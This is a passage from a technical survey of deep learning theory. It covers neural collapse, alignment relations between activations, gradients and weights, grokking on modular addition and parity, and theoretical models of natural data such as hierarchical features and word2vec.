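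With residual connections, adding blocks reduces the total squared weight needed to transform activations. For example, a chain of blocks that each multiply their input by 1 + x, where x is the block's weight, can multiply a number by 20 with a total squared weight of about 1.2 if it has ten blocks, and about 0.09 if it has a hundred. As the number of blocks grows, the total squared weight required to move activations wherever they are needed goes to zero, as the unconstrained-features model assumes. Further blocks can copy a collapsed representation with zero weights, so the low-rank solution loses its advantage.

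Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) used this observation in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* to prove that all global optima of such networks approach neural collapse as the number of blocks L grows, with a distance of order 1/√L up to logarithms. The theorem covers cross-entropy and squared loss at a fixed strength of weight decay, but only for blocks with one weight matrix. Feedforward blocks in transformers usually have two. Such a block multiplies by 1 + x², and the total squared weight no longer vanishes with depth. For these blocks, the proof requires the weight decay outside the last layer to shrink as L grows. At constant weight decay, the optimum does not collapse for some data sets.

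The proof requires only that training examples be distinct, or that identical contexts have identical labels. Its construction assigns a separate group of blocks to each training example and moves the examples one at a time. This works equally well for shuffled labels, so the theorem justifies the unconstrained-features model by showing that very deep networks can memorise with small weights. In transformers, the vanishing weights also make attention nearly uniform over earlier tokens. Language pretraining violates the label assumption because the same context can have many continuations, and Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse there.

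When networks with 2 to 34 blocks were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, the collapse measures improved with depth, roughly as a power law. The theorem concerns global optima, but the experiments used ordinary gradient-based training.

### Six relations in every layer

Neural collapse describes the final layers of a classifier. Ziyin and colleagues proposed a law for most hidden layers of any network, the Canonical Representation Hypothesis. It states that the six alignment relations from the first section all hold after training. If H, G, H′ and G′ are the averages of hhᵀ, ggᵀ, h′h′ᵀ and g′g′ᵀ, where h′ = Wh and g and g′ are the negative loss gradients at h and h′, the relations are

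H ∝ G ∝ WᵀW on the input side, and H′ ∝ G′ ∝ WWᵀ on the output side.

Each line contains three pairwise relations, and any two of them imply the third.

Together the six relations force all non-zero eigenvalues of WWᵀ to be equal. Since H ∝ WᵀW, H′ = WHWᵀ ∝ (WWᵀ)². But H′ is also proportional to WWᵀ, so WWᵀ is proportional to its own square, which is possible only if its non-zero eigenvalues are equal. The layer therefore discards some directions and scales the rest by the same factor, up to a rotation. Ziyin and colleagues proved that neural collapse is a special case. For a classifier that fits its labels exactly, and whose loss gradients at the output vary equally in all directions, the six relations hold in the last layer if and only if the layer has collapsed.

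### Learning, noise and weight decay in balance

The derivation of the output-side relations starts from one step of stochastic gradient descent on one example, with learning rate η and weight decay λ:

W ← W + η(g′hᵀ − λW).

If h stays fixed, h′ on that example changes by η(|h|²g′ − λh′). Now multiply out the change in h′h′ᵀ, average over examples, and drop terms of order η²λ. Assume also that |h|² is close to its average z for every example, as in a high-dimensional Gaussian vector or a normalised layer. If H′ has stopped changing, then

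0 = z(E[g′h′ᵀ] + E[h′g′ᵀ]) + ηz²G′ − 2λH′,

where E denotes the average. The first term is the effect of learning. The second comes from the random fluctuations of the gradient, which enlarge the representation, and the third from weight decay, which shrinks it.

Two further conditions turn this balance into proportionality. At a local minimum, the zero-gradient condition behind FACT, E[g′hᵀ] = λW, gives E[g′h′ᵀ] = λWWᵀ. If WWᵀ has also stopped changing on average, the second-order part of its update must vanish, which gives zG′ = λ²WWᵀ. Substituting both into the balance yields

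H′ = z(1 + ηλ/2)WWᵀ,

so H′, G′ and WWᵀ are all proportional. The calculation counts only the effect of a step on the example that produced it, although the step also changes h′ for every other example.

Exchanging the roles of activations and gradients gives the input-side relations, including WᵀW ∝ G, the variant of the NFA that uses loss gradients. For a single output and the squared loss, this variant weights each example in the AGOP by its squared remaining error. Ziyin and colleagues argue that it is more fundamental because it does not depend on arbitrary units. Multiplying one of several outputs by 10 and having the loss divide it by 10 again changes the AGOP, but not the training problem or the loss gradients at the hidden layers.

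### Why the assumptions conflict

At a local minimum, W and WWᵀ can both be stationary only if every update is zero. The case of a single weight w shows why. A step Δw changes w² by 2wΔw + (Δw)², so if the average step is zero, the average change in w² is the average of (Δw)², which is positive unless every step is zero. With one example per step, zero updates require g′hᵀ = λW for every example. Since g′hᵀ has rank one, W could then have rank at most one.

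Larger batches raise the limit on the rank to the batch size, but the updates still fluctuate unless the batch is large enough. Training on the whole data set at once removes the fluctuations. The relation between G′ and WWᵀ then loses its source, because WWᵀ is stationary at any minimum. The exact theorem therefore applies to very few networks. Ziyin and colleagues consider this conflict a primary reason the hypothesis fails, and expect it to be worst in early layers, where the updates have high rank.

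Weak weight decay causes another kind of failure. Since zG′ = λ²WWᵀ, the gradients must become extremely small before G′ aligns with WWᵀ, which may take impractically long. The relations between H′ and WWᵀ and between G and WᵀW don't include the λ² factor.

### Power laws when some relations fail

If one relation holds on each side of a layer, the matrices are still related by powers. Suppose that H ∝ WᵀW and G′ ∝ WWᵀ. Then H′ = WHWᵀ ∝ (WWᵀ)², which is proportional to (G′)². A direction with twice the gradient eigenvalue has four times the activation eigenvalue. Ziyin and colleagues worked out all nine combinations, three of which are:

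| Input-side relation | Output-side relation | Consequence for H′ |
|---|---|---|
| H ∝ WᵀW | H′ ∝ G′ | H′ ∝ G′ |
| H ∝ WᵀW | G′ ∝ WWᵀ | H′ ∝ (G′)² |
| H ∝ G | G′ ∝ WWᵀ | H′ ∝ (G′)³ |

Other combinations give negative powers. If G ∝ WᵀW and H′ ∝ G′, then H is proportional to the inverse of WᵀW on the directions that the layer keeps, so the layer amplifies weak features and damps strong ones.

In a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, trained on web text, the measured exponent between H′ and G′ was about 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in the remaining four. These values closely match the predictions, but they don't identify which relations hold, because several combinations give an exponent of 1. Nearly all the positive exponents in the experiments lay between 1/3 and 3, as predicted, but a range that wide is a weak test.

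### Results by layer and architecture

The clearest support for all six relations comes from the last two layers, both fully connected, of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Every alignment score exceeded 0.7 early in training and kept rising. The score is again the Pearson correlation between matrix entries, so it may overstate how close the matrices are to being proportional. When the same architecture was trained on unlabelled images, H and G aligned well in the fully connected layers but less well in the convolutional ones.

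For the transformer, Ziyin and colleagues focused on the alignment between activations and gradients at the output of each attention head. This alignment was stronger within heads than between different heads, and far above the score of 0.14 for random matrices of similar rank. The result supports only one of the hypothesis's six relations in a language model.

In fully connected networks, alignment improved towards the output, and if a layer was almost perfectly aligned, all later layers were too. With strong weight decay, all six relations held. With weak weight decay, the two that held best were those between H′ and WWᵀ and between G and WᵀW, as the theory predicts. The effect of batch size matched the theory less well, since larger batches improved alignment in later layers but worsened it in earlier ones. In one network, a plot of the entries of H′ against those of G′ showed three branches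 instead of a single line, which Ziyin and colleagues take as a sign that activation lengths depend on direction, contrary to their assumption.

The two bodies of work also differ on the effect of weight decay. In the networks of Ziyin and colleagues, increasing weight decay always improved alignment. Súkeník and colleagues, however, found that strong weight decay prevents neural collapse, which the six relations would require in a last layer that fits its labels. The experiments do not directly contradict each other, since Súkeník and colleagues used values hundreds of times larger, but the trend probably reverses somewhere between the two ranges, at least for classifiers.

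### Stationarity and the path of training

A stationarity condition can predict how the end state depends on settings such as weight decay, which is useful because an experimenter can vary them. Like FACT, it does not determine which directions the layer keeps, and it cannot explain alignment that appears while the network is still changing. The ResNet's scores were high early in training, and the transformer's activations and gradients stayed aligned for most of training.

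The update rule suggests a simpler reason for early alignment. Apart from weight decay, a step on one example moves h′ by η|h|²g′, so the representation accumulates gradient directions from the start. Once these contributions outweigh the random initial activations, H′ should resemble an average of past gradient matrices, whether or not training reaches a balance. This is only a heuristic argument, since the gradients change during training. Jacot and colleagues prove that the network fits the data first and its layers become balanced later, but only for the linear layers at the end of a network whose first layer has as many neurons as there are training examples.

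## Controlled experiments on modular addition and parity

An experimenter can know which features are correct in small algorithmic tasks, unlike in photographs and text. In the task of addition modulo p, the inputs are two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, and the label is the remainder of a + b after division by p. The whole distribution has p² examples, and the experimenter chooses which of them to train on. Each number has its own input unit, so a neuron's weights form a short list, with one entry per number, that the experimenter can plot and read.

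Power and colleagues first reported grokking on tasks such as modular addition in 2022. Their networks correctly classified every pair of inputs in the training set long before their accuracy on the remaining pairs suddenly improved.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a small transformer had learned for this task. The network represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/p, and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. These waves are called Fourier features. The score for a candidate answer c is

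cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which, for prime p, equals 1 if c is the correct remainder and is smaller otherwise. A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so the network never has to divide. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and activations and by removing Fourier components from the network.

For example, 3 + 4 leaves the remainder 2 modulo 5. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
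|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Frequencies 3 and 4 have the same cosines as frequencies 2 and 1, respectively. With frequency 1 or 2 alone, the correct answer leads the closest candidate by 0.69. Adding the two frequencies gives it a lead of 2.5 over every other candidate.

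Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed how a two-layer network with a quadratic activation can compute these scores. A neuron has an input weight u_a for each value of the first number, an input weight v_b for each value of the second, and an output weight w_c for each answer. It adds (u_a + v_b)²w_c to the score of c. Let u_a = cos(ωa + φ) and v_b = cos(ωb + ψ), where ω = 2πk/p. Then

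If u_a = cos(ωa + φ) and v_b = cos(ωb + ψ), then (u_a + v_b)² = 1 + ½cos(2ωa + 2φ) + ½cos(2ωb + 2ψ) + cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ − ψ).

Only the term in a + b is useful. Multiplying that term by w_c = cos(ωc + φ + ψ) produces ½cos(ω(a + b − c)), where the phases φ and ψ have cancelled. The unwanted terms still contain phases, so they nearly cancel when summed over many neurons with random phases.

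Some networks use the same input weights for both numbers, which forces φ = ψ. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that two unwanted terms then survive and create false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the correct one. The network still answers correctly because it outputs the answer with the highest score.

Networks that learn Fourier features can still use different algorithms. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that networks can also learn the pizza algorithm, their name for an alternative to the rotation method, and can run several algorithms in parallel.

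### Why these features have the largest margin

Gromov trained two-layer networks on about half of the pairs for p = 97, using plain gradient descent on the squared loss. The trained weights were periodic and nearly satisfied the condition on the phases. His formula proves that Fourier features are sufficient for the task, but other weights fit the same data without them.

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explain the preference in terms of the margin. The margin of an example is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. A network's margin is its smallest margin over all examples, after its weights are scaled to unit size. Wei and colleagues had proved that as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero, the margins of networks that minimise the cross-entropy loss plus the penalty approach the largest possible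 value.

Morwani and colleagues proved that if a network has a quadratic activation, at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest margin on all p² examples, then each neuron uses a single frequency and the network as a whole uses every frequency. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem with the same phase condition as Gromov's construction.

The proof replaces the smallest margin with an average over all examples and all wrong answers. This average is never below the smallest margin, and it splits into a separate contribution from each neuron. The best individual neurons each have a single frequency. The proof then combines such neurons so that, on every example, every wrong answer scores below the correct one by the same amount, which makes the smallest margin equal to the average. The sums in the table for p = 5 have this property, but neither frequency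 has it alone, which is why the network needs every frequency.

The theorem measures the size of the weights by adding the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. A neuron's output is also cubic in its weights, so splitting the output among several neurons does not change the total. Ordinary weight decay adds squares instead, so concentrating the output in a few neurons would give a smaller total, and the theorem does not apply. Morwani and colleagues still found similar waves in a ReLU network they trained with ordinary weight decay on addition modulo 71.

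Applying the theorem to trained networks also assumes that they reach the largest margin. The trained quadratic networks came close, but the two-neuron example of Vardi and colleagues shows that gradient flow can stop short of it. Because the theorem uses all p² examples for training, it cannot explain how a network predicts unseen pairs.

### How training selects frequencies

*Alternating Gradient Flows* predicts the order in which a network with very small initial weights learns the frequencies. It replaces the usual input units with a template vector and represents the number a by shifting the template's entries a places. Kunin and his co-authors proved that, from almost every starting direction, a neuron near zero turns towards the frequency with the largest Fourier coefficient in the template. Once a group of neurons has learned that frequency, the remaining error has the same form without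 it, and the process repeats.

They tested this with p = 20 and a template whose coefficients were 10, 5 and 2.5 at three frequencies. The network learned the frequencies in that order, and the predicted loss at successive levels is about 6.6, 1.6, 0.3 and 0. The estimated wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the wait eight times longer if the inactive neurons start at the same size. The usual encoding has a single 1 as its template, so all its coefficients are equal and the theorem does not determine which frequency the network learns first.

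A neuron's random initial weights determine which frequency it learns. He et al. trained 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron began with a mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with one, and between them the neurons covered all 11. To explain this, they analysed gradient flow from small weights with a quadratic activation. They proved that the frequencies in a neuron grow separately at first, at rates that depend on their sizes and on how far their input and output phases are from matching. The frequency that remains tends to be one that starts large, with its phases nearly matched.

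A simplified equation shows why one frequency wins so decisively. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the early growth of each frequency with weight decay λ. If its phases already match and its coefficients in u, v and w all have size r, their equations reduce to

dr/dt = Cr² − λr,

where C is a constant. Without weight decay, r = r₀/(1 − Cr₀t), which becomes infinite at time 1/(Cr₀). If one frequency starts 20% larger than another, the smaller one has grown only sixfold when the larger one diverges. Real weights stop growing once the output reaches the size of the labels, but a very small start leaves time for a large gap to open. With weight decay, a frequency whose initial size is below λ/C shrinks to zero, so λ acts as a threshold for survival.

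He et al. write the weights as sums of waves from the outset, while Wang et al. derive the waves from statistics of the training data. For a fixed first number a, the correct answer is the second number shifted by a places, so the matrix that pairs second numbers with answers is a cyclic shift. Cyclic shifts commute, so they share a set of eigenvectors, the Fourier waves. The same method correctly predicted the frequencies that a network learned for XOR, a different operation on two numbers.

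Evidence from He and colleagues suggests that the learned solution does not depend on whether the activation is ReLU or quadratic. They replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the exponential, and fell to chance with x or x³, which have no even part. This supports using the square to study the final solution, though not necessarily to study how training reaches it.

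### Learning from part of the table

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) describes how a two-layer network could first fit its training pairs and later learn features that work for the other pairs. Tian divides training into three stages:

1. The output layer fits the labels using the random hidden features. At first the gradient that reaches the hidden neurons is mostly noise. Weight decay then keeps the fit slightly short of the labels, and the remaining error produces a gradient that carries information about them.
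2. Each hidden neuron uses this gradient to climb an energy function, which measures how strongly its activations correlate with the labels. The neurons act almost independently.
3. Neurons with similar features push one another apart, and the gradient concentrates on features that are still missing.

Tian proved that when p is odd, the activation is quadratic and training uses all p² examples, the local maxima of the energy are exactly the single-frequency features. These maxima remain with high probability if the number of random training pairs is at least of order p log p. For p = 127, p log p is about 615, out of 16,129 pairs, but the bound also has an unstated constant factor. In experiments, the fraction of pairs needed for generalisation fell as p increased, roughly as predicted.

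With too few training pairs, other maxima appear that only memorise. Near the boundary between too few pairs and enough, the learning rate can determine which kind of maximum the network reaches. With p = 127 and 20% of the pairs, Tian's networks found Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 they found a solution that had higher energy but did not generalise.

The six accounts rest on different assumptions:

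| Work | Main assumptions | Step not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Quadratic activation; many neurons with random phases | Training finds the constructed weights |
| Morwani and colleagues | Quadratic activation; all p² examples; cubic norm | Training reaches the largest margin |
| *Alternating Gradient Flows* | Quadratic activation; very small weights; all p² examples; neurons that become active in groups | Gradient flow follows the two-step approximation on this task |
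| Tian | Quadratic activation for the energy maxima; wide hidden layer; nearly independent neurons | When one stage gives way to the next |
| He and colleagues | Quadratic activation and small weights for the main theory | The account of grokking, which comes from experiments |
| Wang and colleagues | Small weights; smooth activation with curvature at zero | The early equations stay accurate as the weights grow |

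### Grokking without neurons

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained a recursive feature machine on modular arithmetic. This kernel method updates its similarity measure using the average gradient outer product. It solves each kernel regression exactly, so its training loss is zero in every round. With p = 61, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero and the test loss stayed flat for about eight rounds, then accuracy rose sharply to 100%.

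The feature matrix had been changing all along. For addition, it developed circulant blocks, in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of these blocks are again Fourier waves. For multiplication, the same pattern appeared after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Fully connected networks trained on these tasks also developed circulant blocks in WᵀW.

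Mallinar and colleagues then transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices before training. An ordinary kernel method could now learn the task, and neural networks learned it much faster. This result is stronger evidence than the resemblance between the two models because the experimenters supplied the structure themselves. It also suggests that the task requires the circulant pattern but not particular frequencies.

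Recursive feature machines learn Fourier features without hidden neurons or gradient descent, so neither competition within neurons nor the bias of gradient descent toward large margins can be the only way these features arise. Neural networks and recursive feature machines learn from the same data, in which adding one to a and subtracting one from b leaves the label unchanged. An explanation that starts from this symmetry, such as that of Wang and colleagues, is more likely to cover both. It would still need a separate argument for recursive feature machines, since their equations describe gradient flow in a network.

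While the test loss was flat, the blocks gradually became closer to circulant and the feature matrix became more similar to that of the fully trained model. Neither change could have been used as an advance warning on an unfamiliar task, because measuring the first requires knowing the right structure and measuring the second requires the finished model.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

The relevant features are also known in parity tasks, where the label is the product of k of the n random input bits. Gradient methods fail when k is large, but networks can learn parities with small k. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained various architectures on such tasks. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. On small instances, the drop came after about n^O(k) steps, which is close to the lower bound for statistical-query algorithms.

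Random search would take a similar number of steps, so the step count alone cannot show how the network finds the bits. Barak and colleagues ruled out random search with a theoretical analysis, which showed that gradient descent steadily amplifies the correct bits because of a gap between Fourier coefficients in the average gradient.

A single ReLU neuron whose weights are each +1 or −1 shows where this gap comes from. For a loss that rewards correlation with the label, the gradient on bit i is proportional to the average of the parity times xᵢ, counting inputs that leave the neuron inactive as zero. When k = 4, the parity times xᵢ is a product of three bits if bit i belongs to the parity, because xᵢ cancels, and a product of five bits otherwise. The neuron is active when a majority of the bits match the signs of its weights, and a majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer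 bits. For n = 51, the averages are about 0.0011 for each relevant bit and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one, a ratio of about 16.

Repeated steps can therefore enlarge the relevant weights long before the network predicts the parity. Meanwhile, the loss barely changes, because the output correlates with the label only to the extent that it depends on all four bits together. Distinguishing a difference of 0.001 from sampling error also takes on the order of a million examples, which is consistent with the long plateau. According to Gromov, the amplification explanation applies to large mini-batches.

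Morwani and colleagues proved that, for a network with activation xᵏ, maximizing the margin requires weights of equal magnitude on all the relevant bits.

### Grokking with and without weight decay

On modular addition, Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies they had identified to track training before the test loss fell. They distinguished three phases: memorisation, formation of the Fourier algorithm, and a cleanup that removes the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adds that the general algorithm exists before the cleanup but performs poorly because the memorised solution interferes with it. Weight decay is an obvious candidate for the cause of the cleanup.

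Several experiments support its importance. Tian trained 2,048 hidden neurons on 40% of the pairs for p = 71. The networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with none. Wang and colleagues used 80% of the pairs and replaced a tenth of the training labels with random numbers. Four strengths of weight decay gave four outcomes:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including random ones; 0% on unseen pairs |
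| 0.0001 | Nearly 100% on all training labels and on unseen pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Training does not converge |

Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay or any other regularisation, so weight decay is not necessary for grokking in general. It did make the networks grok faster and with less data. Recursive feature machines also grokked when fitted exactly to the training data, with no regularisation penalty.

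Tian's stages could reconcile these results. If the output layer fits the labels perfectly, the error disappears and the hidden layer stops learning. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, but even without it, the hidden layer can learn enough before the fit is complete. Tian reports that Gromov's result depends on a large initial learning rate, which would strengthen the early gradient to the hidden layer. Tian calls weight decay sufficient but not necessary, though the failure at 0.001 shows that whether it is sufficient depends on its strength.

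### Grokking with fixed features

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2024 that grokking is a transition from lazy to rich training, in which the network first fits the training set with its initial features and later develops useful ones. This agrees with Gromov's observation that the periodic structure is absent during overfitting and forms during grokking.

However, delayed generalisation does not always require new features. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) report a theorem by Xu, Vardi and Safran about ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay). The model can grok when it is trained by gradient descent on fixed features with more weights than examples, and the delay grows like 1/λ as the weight decay λ shrinks. Some combinations of weights affect predictions on new inputs but not on the training examples. The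 gradient of the training error does not change these combinations, so only weight decay shrinks them, in proportion to e^(−λt). They take about 4.6/λ to fall to 1% of their initial values, long after the training error has become small.

Kam and colleagues found that this delay can vanish on modular arithmetic. They trained a linear model on a set of Fourier waves to compute a − b with p = 97. With a small set, the model generalised without a delay. As they enlarged the set, its best accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100% to about 7%, and grokking never occurred. With 4,225 waves, accuracy was 18.5%, but it rose to 100% when they disabled all but 1,089 of them. Whether a model with fixed features groks therefore depends on which features it has. They tested only λ = 0.01, and they expect the delay to return as λ approaches zero.

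Features change in networks trained on modular addition, and in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured when they become useful. They trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, using an update rule related to Muon, and chose in advance which window of training to examine. In all 20 runs, the network classified every training pair correctly throughout the window and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The share of hidden activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. This share is only 0.4 even in Morwani and colleagues' maximum-margin networks, because squaring also produces terms in a − b, 2a and 2b.

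Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features at various points in training, using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so part of the delay arose because the network's output layer lagged behind features that were already good enough for the task. They proved that features and accuracy can improve while the loss is nearly flat, but the proof covers only specially constructed initial weights, and the evidence for ordinary random weights is experimental.

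## From idealised inputs to natural data

A theorist can write down the whole input distribution when the inputs are Gaussian vectors, random bits or entries in an addition table. Nobody can do this for photographs or text, and Simon and colleagues concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Theorists have instead built models around single properties of natural data, such as the recurring patterns in images, the division of objects into parts and subparts, or the tendency of some words to occur together far more often than chance would predict.

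### Patterns that correlate with the label

Shi and colleagues' theorem about images made of patterns requires each of the k relevant patterns to correlate with the label. Parity labels can meet this condition. For example, suppose k = 5 and the label is +1 when the number of relevant patterns in the image is odd and −1 otherwise. In half of the images, every pattern appears independently with probability 1/2. In the other half, the five relevant patterns appear either all together or not at all, with equal probability. Across all images, each relevant pattern then has a covariance of 0.25 with the label.

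Because of this covariance, once the mean has been subtracted from the inputs, the first gradient step moves each neuron's weights roughly along the average of yx, which is a multiple of the sum of the five relevant patterns. A neuron with weights in this direction responds to the number of relevant patterns present, and 3(k + 1) such neurons with different thresholds can compute the label exactly. The features depend on the input structure. For a mixture of Gaussian clusters, Shi and colleagues found that the gradients point close to the cluster centres.

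Shi and colleagues simulated the pattern model with 100 patterns, five of them relevant, and parity labels. After one gradient step, a classifier fitted to the hidden features reached only about 52% test accuracy, because small errors along the many background patterns added up. The second step shrank these errors relative to the relevant patterns, and accuracy rose to about 100%. Two methods with fixed features did significantly worse. When all the patterns were made independent and equally likely to be present or absent, the network and both fixed-feature methods fell to near chance.

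The simulation adds to the theorems, which are weak at this size. It used m = 300, whereas the positive theorem requires m to be at least 244 million, up to a constant, and the negative theorem rules out success only with fewer than about 211 queries.

Removing the structure from photographs is harder. Shi and colleagues trained a teacher network on CIFAR-10, used it to label an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and Gaussian noise, and trained a student on the result. The student did about as well on the photographs as a network trained on them directly, but it learned the noise images more slowly and less accurately. The difference was smaller with handwritten digits. The experiment shows that inputs affect learning even when one network supplies all the labels. It doesn't test whether photographs are sums of patterns. The teacher's labels on noise may also follow an unusually irregular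 rule, since nothing in its training constrained them.

### Redundant and irrelevant features

Photographs often contain redundant features. Wheels, windows or headlights, for example, may each be enough to recognise a car. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li represent this redundancy with a multi-view data model. Each class has several features, most images show all of them, and the rest show only some. A single network tends to learn the features that its random initial weights favour. Once these are enough to classify the images that show every feature, the gradient from those images nearly vanishes, and the network memorises the remaining images without learning the features it missed.

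Networks with different initial weights miss different features, so averaging their outputs helps. If a class has two features and each network learns one of them at random, the chance that ten networks all miss a given feature is about one in a thousand.

Networks can also learn features that are useless for the task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, proved this for inputs of the form

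x = y Σ_core zⱼmⱼ + Σ_background zⱼmⱼ,

where the mⱼ are perpendicular patterns and the amounts zⱼ lie between 0 and 1, independently of the label y and of one another. The core patterns change sign with the label. The background patterns contain no information about it.

For a neuron with a positive output weight, the gradient along a background pattern is proportional to the average of yzⱼ, where inputs that leave the neuron inactive count as zero. In a linear network every input counts, so the two classes cancel. But a ReLU neuron comes to respond almost exclusively to one class during training. If zⱼ averages 1/2 and the classes are equally common, the average of yzⱼ is then 0.25 instead of zero, and the neuron's weight on the background pattern grows. Weight decay at the strength the theorem allows does not prevent this.

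On data like the training set, the extra weight on background patterns does little harm, and the loss becomes small. If these patterns change sign in new data, they reduce the input to these neurons and can switch them off, so that they no longer respond to the core patterns either. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss on such data stays large.

By contrast, background patterns barely enter the weights in the theorem of Shi and colleagues, partly because Shi and colleagues subtract the mean from the inputs. When zⱼ averages zero, the term that causes contamination nearly vanishes, even for a neuron that responds to one class.

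The evidence from deep networks is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained student networks to reproduce the representations of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The students did about as well as CLIP on familiar kinds of images, but closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP on ImageNet-based tests with unfamiliar images. The students' neurons had become selective for a few classes, as the theory predicts. In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues padded CIFAR-10 images with red pixels unrelated to the label, and visualisations of a trained network's deep features showed clear colour differences.

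Pattern models do not require labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that learns by pulling the representations of related inputs together and pushing those of unrelated inputs apart. The weight a neuron gives to a pattern scales with the pattern's frequency, so a pattern ten times rarer than the most common one gets about a tenth of the weight. When some patterns are rare, fewer neurons specialise in a single pattern.

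### Objects made of parts

A pattern model has only one level, so it offers no reason to use more than a couple of layers. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model to study depth. A class label generates a group of s high-level features, each of these generates a group of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Every feature can generate any of m groups, which are called synonyms because exchanging them never changes the label. No two features can generate the same group. The rules are random but fixed for the whole data set.

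Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 possible features at each level, 8 synonyms per feature, groups of two, and three levels. An input is then a string of 8 symbols, and there are 8⁸, or 16.8 million, possible inputs. The label depends on the whole string, so this is not a multi-index model with a few hidden directions. In experiments, deep convolutional networks learned such tasks from about

P* = n_c mᴸ

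examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Two-layer networks instead needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs, a number that grows exponentially with the length of the string. So did deep networks in the lazy regime, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

The formula comes from the number of examples needed to recognise synonyms by counting. Within each class, synonyms occur equally often, whereas the frequencies of other groups differ because the rules are random. In the example, a class can produce the pair at a given position through 8³ = 512 sequences of choices, spread over 64 possible pairs. With an average of 8 sequences per pair, the frequencies vary by roughly 1/√8, or 35%. In a training set of P examples, a given pair appears at that position in a given class about P/512 times, with a relative sampling error of √(512/P),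 which drops to the same 35% when P = 4,096. The calculation treats the sequences as independent, but a fuller version gives the same formula when m is large.

Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network whose input is a single group of symbols. One gradient step changes each neuron's response to the group by a weighted sum of the group's counts in each class. Synonyms have equal expected counts, so with enough examples the neuron responds to them equally.

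Depth allows the network to repeat the process. Replacing each pair with the feature that generated it halves the length of the string and leaves a problem of the same kind with one level fewer. To see whether trained networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed. Exchanging synonyms at the lowest level had little effect from the second layer on, and exchanging them one level higher had little effect from the third layer on. This insensitivity appeared at the same training set size for all levels, which was about the size at which the network learned the task.

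In a version of the task where every group is equally common in every class, deep networks stayed close to chance even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this version is the parity problem. Depth therefore helps only if the groups correlate with the label. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) likewise describes these correlations as necessary.

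Experiments and a matching calculation strongly support the formula within the model, but no theorem covers the full training of the deep network. The evidence that the formula applies to photographs is much weaker. Taking L = 3 and m between 5 and 15 for CIFAR-10 gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable with what modern networks need. However, Cagnetta and colleagues chose these values because they seemed reasonable, and the estimate changes by a factor of 27 across this range of m.

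### Features from word counts

With text, a theory can start from measured statistics instead of an invented distribution. The word2vec algorithm gives each word a vector, called its embedding, and adjusts the vectors so that words that often occur near each other have large inner products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of it. They used one vector per word instead of two, replaced the loss with its Taylor approximation for small vectors, and weighted the word pairs so that each contributes equally. Training then minimises

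‖WWᵀ − M‖²,

where the rows of W are the embeddings and

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j)).

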